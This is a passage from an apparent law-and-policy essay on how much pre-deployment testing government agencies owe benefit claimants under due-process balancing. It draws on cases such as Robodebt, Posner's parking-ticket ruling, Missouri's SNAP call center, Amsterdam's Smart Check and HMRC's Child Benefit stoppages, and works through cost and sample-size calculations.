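Robodebt also supports the case for better appeals. The tribunal found the central fault from individual cases, without a validation study, and the system continued because the departments ignored the rulings. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, as minister for government services, cited the Commission's finding that an effective tribunal is essential both to protect individuals and to hold the government to account. By his account, the tribunal began ruling against averaging in 2016. If the government had ended the program after the first ruling, it would have stopped about three years earlier and spared most of the victims. But it would still have sent out the first year's debts, and the fault would have been found only because somebody managed to appeal.

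Individual complaints also reveal faults that no tester thought to look for. In January 2017 an employee of Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, described five kinds of error to a journalist, none of which was averaging. For example, the system sometimes counted the same income twice because it had misidentified the employer, or included income that it should have left out. A tester who concentrated on averaging and used clean records could have missed both errors. The affected worker might see immediately that the system had counted her one café job as two.

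A hearing has value even when it doesn't change the result, and testing can't replace that value. Someone the government accuses of taking money dishonestly has an interest in hearing the reasons and answering them in front of a person who can change the decision. Gilman puts dignity at the center of her proposals for this reason. She wants both testing before deployment and human oversight of the decisions, and she considers hearings vital but inadequate against a system-wide fault. Jerry Mashaw, in his theory of due process as management, puts more weight on controlling the quality of decisions across the whole system.

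A good test result is therefore a poor reason to cut back appeals. If Robodebt had been wrong about only 2 percent of the people it billed, about 8,700 people would still have had false debts, and the study would not have shown who they were. They would have needed a clear explanation of the debt, a realistic way to dispute it, and a pause in collection until the government had an answer. The Commission recommended such a pause, which is close to what *Goldberg* required for welfare payments in 1970.

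## The administrative burden: the cost of testing and the cost of delay

A validation study requires staff, cases with known answers, access to the vendor's software, and time, which together make up its burden under the third *Mathews* factor. The study often costs little compared with the system it tests. Waiting for the results can be a much greater burden than running the study, because claimants stay with the old process in the meantime.

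### What a study costs and who pays

The known answers are usually the most expensive part of a test. Suppose an agency picks 1,000 closed cases and has two experienced caseworkers decide each one afresh. At an hour and a half per caseworker per case and $60 an hour, the answers cost $180,000. Adding $50,000 for an analyst and $20,000 for a test copy of the vendor's software brings the total to $250,000. These prices are invented, but even a study several times as expensive would be small next to the $47 million that Michigan's MiDAS cost. The agency can also reuse the cases to test the next version of the software, at least until the law changes.

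An agency with no spare staff will take the caseworkers' 3,000 hours from live claims, so claimants will wait longer. Access to the software depends on the contract, and an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. Ho and colleagues report that Nevada's officials say they ran "dozens of tests" on transcripts of appeal hearings before agreeing to a $1 million contract with Google for software that recommends decisions. Dozens of cases are too few to measure an error rate of a few percent.

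The agency pays for the study, but most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have suffered a wrong decision. An official who looks only at the agency's budget may see a $250,000 expense and no savings. In Michigan, false accusations even brought in money. Federal funding can make testing easier to afford. The federal government pays for all the benefits in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food aid program, and at least half of states' costs of running it. If the federal government accepted a study as an administrative expense, the state would pay at most half the cost. Automation can also save enough to pay for testing. Citron notes that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 percent after automating public benefits.

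### One claimant against the whole system

Citron argued in 2008 that the *Mathews* balance is "ill-equipped" to compare the high fixed cost of working out a computer system's logic with a benefit that grows with each wrong decision the agency corrects. Her example is a claimant who wants an expert to explain at a hearing how the software reached its result. The expert might persuade a hearing officer who assumes that computers don't make mistakes. But a judge who weighed the expert's fee against one person's benefits would probably refuse to require the testimony.

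Suppose the $250,000 study leads to repairs that cut the rate of wrongful decisions by 2 percentage points, and that each wrongful decision causes $5,000 of harm.

| | Counting one case | Counting 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the study per case | $250,000 | $5 |
| Expected harm prevented per case | $100 | $100 |
| Total expected harm prevented | $100 | $5 million |

The study costs 2,500 times what it is worth to a single claimant, so it breaks even at 2,500 cases, which a large benefits program might decide in a week. Its total value to all claimants is 20 times its cost.

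This objection is stronger against how judges may apply the balance than against the balance itself. When Powell considered the burden of earlier hearings, he counted everyone who might ask for one, not just Eldridge. A judge who adds up the costs of everyone's hearings has no good reason to count only one person's benefits. The objection does hold in an individual hearing, where only the claimant's own stake is at issue. Giving every claimant an expert would also be absurdly expensive. If each expert charged as much as the study cost, experts for 50,000 hearings would cost $12.5 billion.

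### Posner's parking tickets

In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Chief Judge Richard Posner (1997) used figures to apply the *Mathews* balancing test to parking tickets. Since 1990 Chicago had handled these tickets in its own civil hearings instead of criminal court. The ticket served as evidence, the officer who wrote it usually did not attend, and the fine could not exceed $100. Drivers argued that due process required the officer to attend for cross-examination.

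Posner first estimated how much police time it would take to require the ticketing officer to attend hearings. The city issued 4 million tickets a year. Drivers contested 5 percent of them, or 200,000, and about a third of those, or 67,000, in person. He assumed that the requirement would double the number of hearings to 134,000, because drivers would hope the officer wouldn't show up, and that officers would attend half of them. At two hours each, those 67,000 appearances would take 134,000 hours a year, the work of 67 full-time officers.

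To estimate the benefit, he used an average fine of $55 and assumed that the officer's presence would cut the chance of wrongly finding a driver liable from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The expected saving was $55 × 0.025, or $1.38 per driver, which he called "a trivial amount". The city therefore did not have to bring in the officers. He used the same reasoning to let the city hire part-time hearing officers at $35 an hour instead of judges.

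The arithmetic is correct, but most of the inputs are guesses. The lawyers supplied the numbers of tickets and challenges at oral argument. Posner assumed the error rates and the length of an appearance, and $55 is the midpoint between the lowest and highest fines. The trial judge had dismissed the suit before the parties gathered much evidence, so nobody had measured how often the hearings reached the wrong result. Posner admitted that his calculations were "inexact, to say the least".

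He also compared the cost to the whole city with the benefit to one driver, the mismatch that Citron later described. Correcting it doesn't change the result here. Multiplying $1.38 by 67,000 appearances gives a benefit of about $92,000 a year, but the city would give up 134,000 hours of police time. The rule would therefore be worthwhile only if an officer's time cost less than about 69 cents an hour. Counting more drivers wouldn't change that figure, because every extra hearing takes another two hours.

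A study of how the city writes tickets would avoid this problem because it costs about the same however many tickets there are. IRRPP, a research institute at the University of Illinois Chicago, compared nearly 3.6 million Chicago tickets from 2012 to 2018 with other city records and found that officers had written 13.2 percent of them, or roughly 475,000, when the parking restriction did not apply. That figure measures mistakes in writing seven kinds of ticket, whereas Posner's 5 percent was a guess at the mistakes left after a hearing, so the first does not correct the second. But his calculation left out drivers who pay a wrong ticket without contesting it, and they matter a lot when 95 percent of tickets go unchallenged.

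A $250,000 study would pay for itself by preventing about 4,500 wrongful $55 tickets, 1 percent of the number the institute found. No driver would pay for such a study alone. Even a court appeal cost $200, twice the maximum fine, and Posner called it "an illusory remedy".

### Holmes v. Knodell

The case for testing looks weaker when the process people must use in the meantime is bad, as it was in Missouri's food aid program. SNAP applicants must complete an interview, and most in Missouri had to do it by telephone. In 2014 the state reprimanded its call center contractor because waits exceeded six minutes. By August 2022 the average wait was an hour and a half, according to KCUR's *Missouri's 'unacceptably long' call center wait times for food assistance got even worse* (2022).

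Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and chronic lung disease, needed to renew her benefits in January 2022. She had no internet access, and nobody answered when she phoned for a form, so she paid a relative to drive her to a state office. Staff there took her application but would not interview her. She then called the interview line. One day there were 472 people ahead of her, and she waited on hold for two hours without reaching anyone. The next day there were 692. In February the state denied her application because she had not completed an interview. She sued, and the state approved her benefits in March 2023.

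The agency had far too few people answering its phones, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri in *Holmes v. Knodell*. Its 200 to 300 call center workers had several other duties. By its own calculation, it needed about 400 working only on interview calls to answer 80 percent of calls within two minutes, the private-sector standard. In July 2023 the average wait was over 50 minutes, and the phone system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. The agency denied almost 60,000 applications that year for lack of an interview. Nobody established how many of those applicants were eligible, so the figure isn't an error rate. In May 2024 the court ruled that the denials violated both federal food aid law and due process.

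Opponents of heavy testing requirements can fairly cite this case as evidence that understaffed offices do serious harm without AI, but it also supports testing the ordinary software that agencies already use. The agency's computer system automatically denied any application without an interview after 30 days, even if the applicant had phoned every day. The telephone system, introduced in 2021, hung up on people when the queue was full and the estimated wait plus two hours ran past closing time. The court blamed an "inadequate automated system" as well as the lack of staff. The agency could have found the problem by comparing its list of denied applicants with its phone records.

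A year after the ruling, Judge Douglas Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri found no progress. In *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), which bears the name of the agency's new director, he reported an average wait of almost 50 minutes on the interview line. He also wrote that the agency had rejected 48 percent of applications solely for a missed interview, though he probably meant 48 percent of denials, the figure he had ordered it to report. The state said it lacked the resources to do better. Harpool found this hard to accept because the federal government paid for all the benefits and half the administrative costs. He ordered the state to keep waits under 20 minutes for 90 percent of callers.

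In August 2026 the federal appeals court canceled that statewide order, partly because it went further than the plaintiffs needed, and sent the case back to Harpool. The court upheld the due process ruling for Holmes and one other applicant, but reversed the rulings under the food aid statute because private individuals can't sue under the provisions the plaintiffs had relied on. In *Holmes v. Bax*, Judge Bobby Shepherd (2026) applied the *Mathews* test and called the cost of giving applicants real access to interviews "comparatively modest", without giving a figure.

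This limit on remedies makes the fixed-cost problem worse, because the cheapest way to help a few plaintiffs is to interview them. During the lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the agency the names of just over three dozen other people who couldn't get through, and it promptly scheduled interviews for all of them, but everyone else still had to use the phone line.

### What delay costs

Other states besides Missouri also have poor records. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures showing that nearly half of food aid denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice, although a denial with inadequate notice may still be correct. During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money.

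Wisconsin built up a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims despite hiring more than 1,300 people. The state worked with Google to train a model on past decisions to identify held-up claims that were safe to pay. The model could release a claim or leave it for staff, but could not deny one. State officials say it cleared the backlog within a month. If the state had first spent a year on validation, many unemployed people would have waited longer for benefits they were owed.

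The officials' account probably gives the model too much credit. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that it removed less than a quarter of the holds the agency cleared during the six months the model was in use. The agency compared the model's predictions with staff decisions at the start, but the state's auditors criticized it for not continuing to measure the model's accuracy. Projected error rates ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent, depending on the week. The comparable federal figure for unemployment decisions is 29 to 33 percent, but it includes procedural faults such as poor explanations, so it doesn't prove that the model did better than staff. Light testing was still easier to defend here than in Michigan, because the model's mistakes led to payments to people who may not have qualified rather than cutting anyone off.

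An agency can weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of deploying too early. Suppose a program decides 4,000 applications a month and wrongly denies 10 percent of them, and each wrongful denial does $2,000 of harm. New software would probably cut the rate to 6 percent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden fault and would wrongly deny 30 percent of applicants for a year before anyone stopped it. The fault would cause 9,600 more wrongful denials than the current program would, or $19.2 million of additional harm. Given the one-in-ten chance, a study certain to detect the fault would be worth $1.92 million.

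If the software is sound, each month of testing also allows 160 avoidable denials, or $320,000 of harm. Since the software is sound nine times out of ten, the expected cost of waiting is $288,000 a month. A $250,000 study that takes six months therefore costs about $1.98 million in total, slightly more than it is worth. The same study done in two months costs $826,000, and the agency should clearly carry it out. In this example, the agency would gain much more from finishing sooner than from finding a cheaper study.

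The argument from delay assumes that the new tool will speed up decisions, which should also be tested. Ho and colleagues describe a case in which the average decision time rose after an agency introduced a software robot for food aid renewals. Officials thought that poor training had led workers to distrust the robot and repeat its work. Some workers even thought the robot's notes requesting a review came from a colleague who was shirking. The robot may not have caused the whole increase, because decision times also depend on other things, such as how quickly claimants send documents.

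### The asymmetry objection and two replies

If the law requires evidence only for new tools, an agency can keep wrongly denying 10 percent of applicants without ever measuring its error rate, but it can't adopt software that would wrongly deny 6 percent until it has proved that figure. The requirement then keeps the worse process in place, and it suits cautious officials, who are more likely to be blamed for a new system's mistakes than for an old system's delays. The objection to this asymmetry is serious, because people who go hungry while they wait for a decision are no better off than people whom software wrongly denies.

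One reply is to also test the human process that a system would replace or assist. Its measured error rate and speed are the human baseline. Ho and colleagues want agencies to have benchmarks that show whether people or machines create the greater risk of wrongly depriving someone of benefits. This need not cost much more, because the agency can have other caseworkers decide the same 1,000 test cases under their normal workload and score their decisions against the expert answers used to test the software. Speed and access cost even less to measure. In 2021 independent researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices and found that less than 40 percent of the calls to unemployment agencies reached a live person.

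An agency with a baseline can approve a tool that is far from perfect because it improves on current practice. But average error rates don't show how errors are distributed. A faulty rule in software makes the same mistake in every case it applies to, possibly all in the same small group, whereas two hundred caseworkers make different mistakes. Beating a very bad process also isn't enough. A system only slightly better than Missouri's interview line might be worth adopting as an emergency measure, but the state would still be violating people's rights.

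The other reply is to exempt small pilots from the full requirement. A pilot uses a system on a limited number of real cases, with safeguards, to measure how well it works. If an agency had to validate a tool completely before trying it on anyone, it could never learn how its staff and claimants would use it. A pilot is also much less dangerous than a full program. A 5 percent error rate affects 15 people in a pilot of 300 cases, compared with 2,500 in a program of 50,000, and staff can check every pilot decision by hand.

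The exemption for pilots needs limits, since an agency could otherwise call a statewide launch a pilot. It should end after a fixed number of cases or on a fixed date. No one in a pilot should lose their income because of the software's output alone, so an official needs to decide independently each case that could end someone's benefits. A tool that can only approve claims, like Wisconsin's, is a good candidate for a pilot.

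### The IRS help line

Government agencies can do this kind of testing, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has done it for decades. Ho and colleagues trace the history of its telephone help line, which opened in 1974 and soon handled nearly 20 million calls a year. In 1978 a congressional committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how many calls the IRS answered, how long people waited and whether the answers were right. The IRS answered about 96 percent of the calls, after an average wait of a minute, and gave correct answers 87 percent of the time. Specialists, who tended to get harder questions, answered correctly 79 percent of the time.

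That first audit used a small sample. Over the next decade the GAO improved its questions and sampling, while the IRS repeatedly objected to its methods. In 1988 the IRS set up its own program of test calls, based on the questions taxpayers really ask, and by the following year the GAO had confirmed that the results were reliable. The program still runs, and in 2023 the IRS reported that 90.4 percent of its answers to tax law questions were correct. Because the questions and methods have changed so much, comparing this figure with the 87 percent of 1978 doesn't show how far the service has improved. But unlike most benefits agencies, the IRS has had a measured human baseline when it considers new technology.

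In 1989, the IRS tried out two computer tools to reduce its staff's errors. One replaced their paper reference books with a searchable database. The other, called an expert system, led them through the questions to ask each caller. Early results suggested that the expert system improved accuracy by 21 percent. The GAO then found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the system "properly, or at all". If many of them had ignored it, something else must have produced at least part of the gain, such as more capable staff in the test group. The expert system might still have worked, but the IRS didn't yet know. The White House budget office refused to fund the project further until the IRS had done more testing.

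A help line is easier to test than a fraud detector because a test caller can ask a tax question with a known answer, while determining whether a claimant meant to cheat requires an investigation. The IRS also faced close scrutiny from Congress and complaints from taxpayers. State benefits agencies run help lines on a similar scale and are now adding chatbots to them. California's unemployment agency received as many as 9.7 million calls in a single week in 2021, while the IRS received 37 million in all of 2023. Yet no comprehensive program checks whether the state agencies answer their phones or give callers the right answers.

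## How much testing is enough: methods and a calculation

The $250,000 study in the examples above compares the software's answers with experts' answers on 1,000 closed cases. An agency could spend less by testing the software on a hundred old files in a week, or more by running software and staff side by side for years. The more expensive methods find faults that the cheaper ones miss, so the choice depends on which faults are likely and how much harm they could do.

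### From old files to live experiments

Testing on past cases costs the least. The agency runs the software on closed cases and compares the results with answers it trusts. This harms nobody and is good at exposing bad rules, such as Robodebt's income averaging. But it doesn't test how staff will interpret the output, and the claimants and the law may have changed since the cases were closed.

The agency should write down what counts as a pass before it sees the results. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes Sunnyvale, a Silicon Valley city that the Clinton administration praised in 1993 for measuring everything it did. When the city's performance index fell, officials changed the weights, and when that didn't help, they dropped the overall index.

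In shadow running, the software processes current cases while staff decide them as usual, without seeing its output. This can reveal problems that don't appear in a tidy test file, such as a data feed that arrives late or a sudden change in who is applying. It costs more because the agency has to connect the software to live records and pay experts to settle disagreements. Suppose software and staff disagree on 400 of 5,000 cases. Experts need to review those 400, but also a sample of the 4,600 agreements, because a model that learned from staff decisions may repeat staff mistakes.

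Unlike either of those methods, a pilot shows what people do with the output, because staff act on the software's results and claimants receive its letters. But pilots usually lack a fair comparison. The US Social Security Administration tried software that groups similar disability appeals, and compared the branches that volunteered to use it with those that refused. As Engstrom and Ho point out, any improvement could have come from keener managers in the branches that volunteered.

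A randomized trial removes that doubt by assigning the tool to cases or staff at random, but it needs a much larger sample. If software cuts wrongful denials from 10 percent to 6 percent, a trial needs about 720 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it cuts them from 3 percent to 2 percent, the trial needs about 3,800 in each. At $180 per expert answer, the price in the earlier example, the first trial's answers would cost about $260,000 and the second's about $1.4 million. Trials also treat people differently by chance, which is hard to defend if one of the treatments could wrongly end somebody's income.

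### Prospective benchmarking

Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies keep testing an AI tool after deployment by having staff decide a random set of cases without it, then comparing those decisions with the ones made using the tool. For example, the Social Security Administration uses a tool called Insight to flag errors in draft disability decisions. Under this proposal, the agency would switch Insight off for some randomly chosen cases and see whether the decisions were worse.

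Prospective benchmarking has some advantages over a single trial. It reveals when a tool's performance slips because claimants or circumstances have changed. An agency can use the staff results as a standard for a contractor's product even if the contractor keeps the code secret. Deciding the reserved cases also keeps some staff able to do the work by hand, in case the agency has to turn the software off.

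Engstrom and Ho admit that staff who have worked with Insight may get into the habit of looking only for the errors it flags, so close agreement between staff and software could hide errors that both miss. They suggest including people with long experience from before the tool arrived. They also admit that staff who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard on the reserved cases, while staff who like the tool might put in less effort. Having teams review the cases would make it harder to skew the results this way, though probably not impossible.

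Another objection is that people in the reserved group lose out if the tool works. Engstrom and Ho answer that nobody knows yet whether it works. Their answer is convincing in the first year but less so in the fifth, so an agency should probably shrink the reserved group as evidence accumulates.

They don't specify how large the group should be, but the trial figures above allow a rough estimate. In a program with 50,000 decisions a year, 720 reserved cases are 1.4 percent of the total and 3,800 are 7.6 percent. An agency that expects a large improvement can therefore check for it by reserving a small share of its cases. One that expects a small improvement has to reserve many more, and may reasonably decide that so small an improvement isn't worth measuring precisely.

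### Matching the method to the use

Ho and colleagues turn the idea that scrutiny should rise with a tool's autonomy into suggestions for particular uses, which the table condenses.

| Use | Suggested evaluation |
|---|---|
| Text recognition | Accuracy on standard test data, then occasional checks of random samples |
| Chatbot for eligibility questions | Realistic test conversations, accuracy by type of question and user, sessions with claims examiners |
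| Fraud detection | Error rates, especially false positives, differences between groups, success of later appeals |
| Help for adjudicators | Quality and speed of decisions, consistency between workers |
| Automatic decisions | Extensive bias tests, field experiments or randomized trials, continuous accuracy checks, regular human review |

They also work through a chatbot example in detail. The agency first measures how many people call its call center, what they ask and how often they get the right answer. It then pilots the chatbot on a small, representative group of users while it continues to measure the call center.

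The comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose 15,000 people a month have questions but only 10,000 of them call. If the chatbot helps the 5,000 who never called, the number of calls may not fall at all, and an agency that bought the chatbot to shorten the queue might conclude the chatbot had failed. People may also take their most unusual questions to the chatbot, or to a person, so the agency should compare accuracy on similar questions.

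These pairings are sensible, but they rest on judgment rather than on data about which methods catch which faults. They also don't specify how many cases to test or how much to spend.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth its cost when

q × d × N × e × L > C + D

Here q is the chance that the system has a serious defect, and d is the chance that the test finds it and the agency acts on the result. The defect adds e to the error rate, and each wrong decision causes a loss of L. N is the number of decisions the system would make before someone found the defect without the test. On the other side, C is the cost of the test and D is the cost of delay. This is the earlier rule for large studies, with the expected fall in the error rate, p₀ − p₁, written as q × d × e.

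Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the system has a defect that would add 5 percentage points to its error rate, and the test has a 90 percent chance of catching it. If the system would make 50,000 decisions in the meantime, the test prevents an average of 0.10 × 0.90 × 50,000 × 0.05, or 225, wrong decisions. If each does $2,000 of harm, the test is worth $450,000, and the agency should pay for the $250,000 study as long as the delay costs less than $200,000. If each does $20 of harm, the same test is worth $4,500, enough to pay for 75 hours of staff time at $60 an hour.

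Some of these numbers depend on the agency. If officials would ignore a bad result, as Robodebt's designers did, d is close to zero however good the test is. N depends on how fast the agency notices problems.

The formula doesn't account for small faults found during testing or for false alarms, in which the agency holds back a sound system. Because it adds up losses across people, it can't replace a minimum level of evidence based on the worst plausible loss to one person.

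### Guessing the chance of a defect

The value of the test is proportional to q, which nobody knows for a new system. This table shows that value for different guesses of q, with d, N and e as before.

| Chance of a defect | Loss of $20 per error | Loss of $2,000 per error | Loss of $20,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $450 | $45,000 | $450,000 |
| 5% | $2,250 | $225,000 | $2.25 million |
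| 10% | $4,500 | $450,000 | $4.5 million |
| 30% | $13,500 | $1.35 million | $13.5 million |

Suppose testing and delay together cost $300,000. When an error costs $20, the test would be worth only $45,000 even if the system were certain to be defective, so it isn't justified. When an error costs $20,000, the test pays for itself if the chance of a defect is above about 0.7 percent, and few people would put the chance lower than that for new software. The agency can therefore decide without a good estimate of q when losses are very small or very large, but the estimate matters in between. At $2,000 per error the break-even point is 6.7 percent, and two honest officials could easily put the chance at 5 and 10 percent and reach opposite conclusions.

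Famous failures such as MiDAS don't help to estimate q, since people study them because they failed. An agency could instead estimate q from its own record. If 3 of its last 20 software launches needed a major repair, the estimate is 15 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 percent. A vendor's estimate will probably be lower than any of these figures.

An agency should usually run a small, inexpensive test before deciding on an expensive study. Expert answers for 100 old cases cost $18,000. Suppose a sound system gets 1 percent of cases wrong, a defective one gets 6 percent wrong, and the agency rejects any system that makes three or more errors in the 100 cases. The agency will then reject about 94 percent of defective systems and about 8 percent of sound ones. If a system passes, the chance that it is defective falls from 10 percent to about 0.7 percent.

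After that, the $250,000 study would be worth only about $30,000. This estimate assumes that the 100 cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle and that the experts' answers are right. It also covers only defects that show up in old files. The remaining danger is mostly in how staff and claimants will use the system, so the agency would do better to spend the money on a pilot.

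### How many cases to check

A common question is how many cases a system must get right in a row before an agency can trust it. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants a sample large enough that a system with an error rate of p or more would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. That requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

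This gives 299 cases for an error rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers. The expert answers would cost about $54,000 for the smaller sample and $540,000 for the larger. In a program with 50,000 decisions, the smaller sample can rule out 500 or more wrong decisions, and the larger 50 or more.

A perfect score is hard to achieve, but allowing errors requires more cases. To support the same claim about a 1 percent error rate, the agency needs 473 cases if it accepts one error and 628 if it accepts two. It has to choose how many errors to accept before testing, because adding cases until the results look good gives much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

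Checking the error rate for each group takes more cases. A random sample of 299 cases will include only about 12 from a group that files 4 percent of claims. Even if the system gets all 12 right, its error rate for that group could be as high as 22 percent. To get 299 members of the group by random sampling, the agency would need about 7,500 cases. Sampling each group separately takes far fewer, with 1,495 cases for five groups.

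The number of groups grows quickly when traits are combined. Splitting claimants by sex, nationality and parenthood, with two categories for each, makes eight groups and requires 2,392 cases. Testing more groups also raises the risk of missing a bad error rate in at least one of them. If an agency checks ten groups at 95 percent confidence each, that risk can reach 40 percent. Keeping it to 5 percent takes 528 cases per group. An agency that can't test that many cases should at least test the groups that its rules are most likely to harm, such as people with irregular wages.

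The cases also have to be the kind that the error rate describes. To show that fewer than 1 percent of a tool's fraud flags are wrong, an agency needs 299 flags. If the tool flags one claim in 50, the agency has to run about 15,000 claims through it to get them, although the experts need to check only the flagged ones.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these methods on Smart Check, a system that scored welfare applications and picked out the ones that staff should investigate. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications and save €2.4 million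 a year.

Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to shadow running. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives three measures of how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

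| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false accusation share) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures and on Dutch applicants by the third. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also measured its caseworkers' decisions, which few governments do, and found that caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

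To correct the model, data scientists gave past faulty applications from non-Western applicants less weight in training and those from Western applicants more. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the test data, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

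Then it ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias came back in the other direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports suggests the score for triggering an investigation was too low. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

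The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and an apparent improvement in performance, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The sources disagree about whether the pilot had a comparison group. Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city without a human baseline to compare it with during the pilot.

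The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose the model flagged 10 percent of the 1,600 applications and half the flags were wrong, about the share of the city's investigations that usually find nothing. That makes 80 wrong flags. If half the applicants were women, a 22 percent difference means about 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large more than 40 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a true 22 percent difference would take around 800 wrong flags, which would require ten times as many applications. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which might still have been too little.

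The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by Deloitte. This was a reasonable price for learning that a system it had meant to use on every applicant might not be fair. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

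In March 2022 an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city to stop, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Better statistics or a bias test could not have resolved that objection, but the city could have settled it before running the model on live applicants.

### The UK child benefit stoppages

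The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), piloted one process and then rolled out a different one. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In 2024 it gave the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office looked for people whose flight records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened next.

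Experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed 527 people who seemed to have kept a UK job. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It concluded that 61 percent were ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit checks. It also estimated that wider use would save £14 for every £1 spent.

HMRC treated the pilot as a success, but 1,411 of the 3,656 claimants (39 percent) were eligible and lost their payments while they proved it. The true share may be higher, because HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply. Michigan had made a similar assumption about people who didn't respond. HMRC used the pilot to measure how much money it could save and gave little attention to what eligible families lost.

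The rollout began in August 2025, and HMRC removed the payroll check from the start of the process. It had planned to use experienced staff but had to use temporary workers, and it thought the check was too complicated for them. In an answer published by UK Parliament (2025), the government said the aim was to "streamline the process". For travel to most European countries, HMRC also sent people an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun that the travel data now covered five years instead of one.

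By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Parents complained to journalists and MPs about lost income and how much evidence they had to produce. HMRC stopped opening enquiries and brought back a simpler payroll check. The National Audit Office compared the results on the same basis, counting everyone whose travel records HMRC had investigated.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
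|---|---|---|
| Travel matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible, or removed by the payroll check | 46% | 59% |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

The missing check explains only part of the harm. When HMRC restored the check, it cleared 5,327 people, or 38 percent of the roughly 14,200 whose payments HMRC had suspended and who were eligible or had evidence of a UK job. It did not clear the other 8,800 or so, partly because payroll records don't cover everyone. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that most of the cases involve people who are self-employed or on benefits, whom the check can't help. Some people might also have kept their payments if the travel data had still covered only one year. HMRC changed several things at once, and later let people confirm their eligibility by phone,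 so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed.

HMRC could have predicted much of this from its pilot, in which the payroll check removed 12.6 percent of the matches. At that rate, 23,794 matches would produce about 3,000 needless suspensions without the check. HMRC could also have paused after the first 2,000 or so enquiries, which it opened before the middle of September. Instead, it sped up to as many as 5,200 a week. Claimants had a month to reply, and if HMRC had waited for those first results, it could have spared most of the families it went on to investigate.

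Pilots need to report results by group, as the Northern Ireland case shows. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared never to have returned. About 800 people in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland. If the proportion was the same in the pilot, roughly 120 people in the pilot lived there, which might have been enough to reveal the problem if anyone had looked at their results separately.

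HMRC says that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments. That didn't protect people, because the process told staff to suspend payments before asking questions. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called the approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee, which monitors public spending. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, had a separate team check every case and gave people at least a month to respond before it stopped any money. It had also added ferry and rail records and restored the payroll check. The first rollout should have been much more like this.

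### Drift and updates

HMRC's staff chose most of the changes that made their pilot results outdated. A system can also get worse when nobody changes it, which engineers call drift. This can happen when a recession brings in claimants with different work histories, a legislature changes an income limit, or people learn what triggers a fraud flag and avoid it. The projected error rate of Wisconsin's unemployment model varied about fivefold from week to week. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to rely more on continuous measurement than on a single test before launch.

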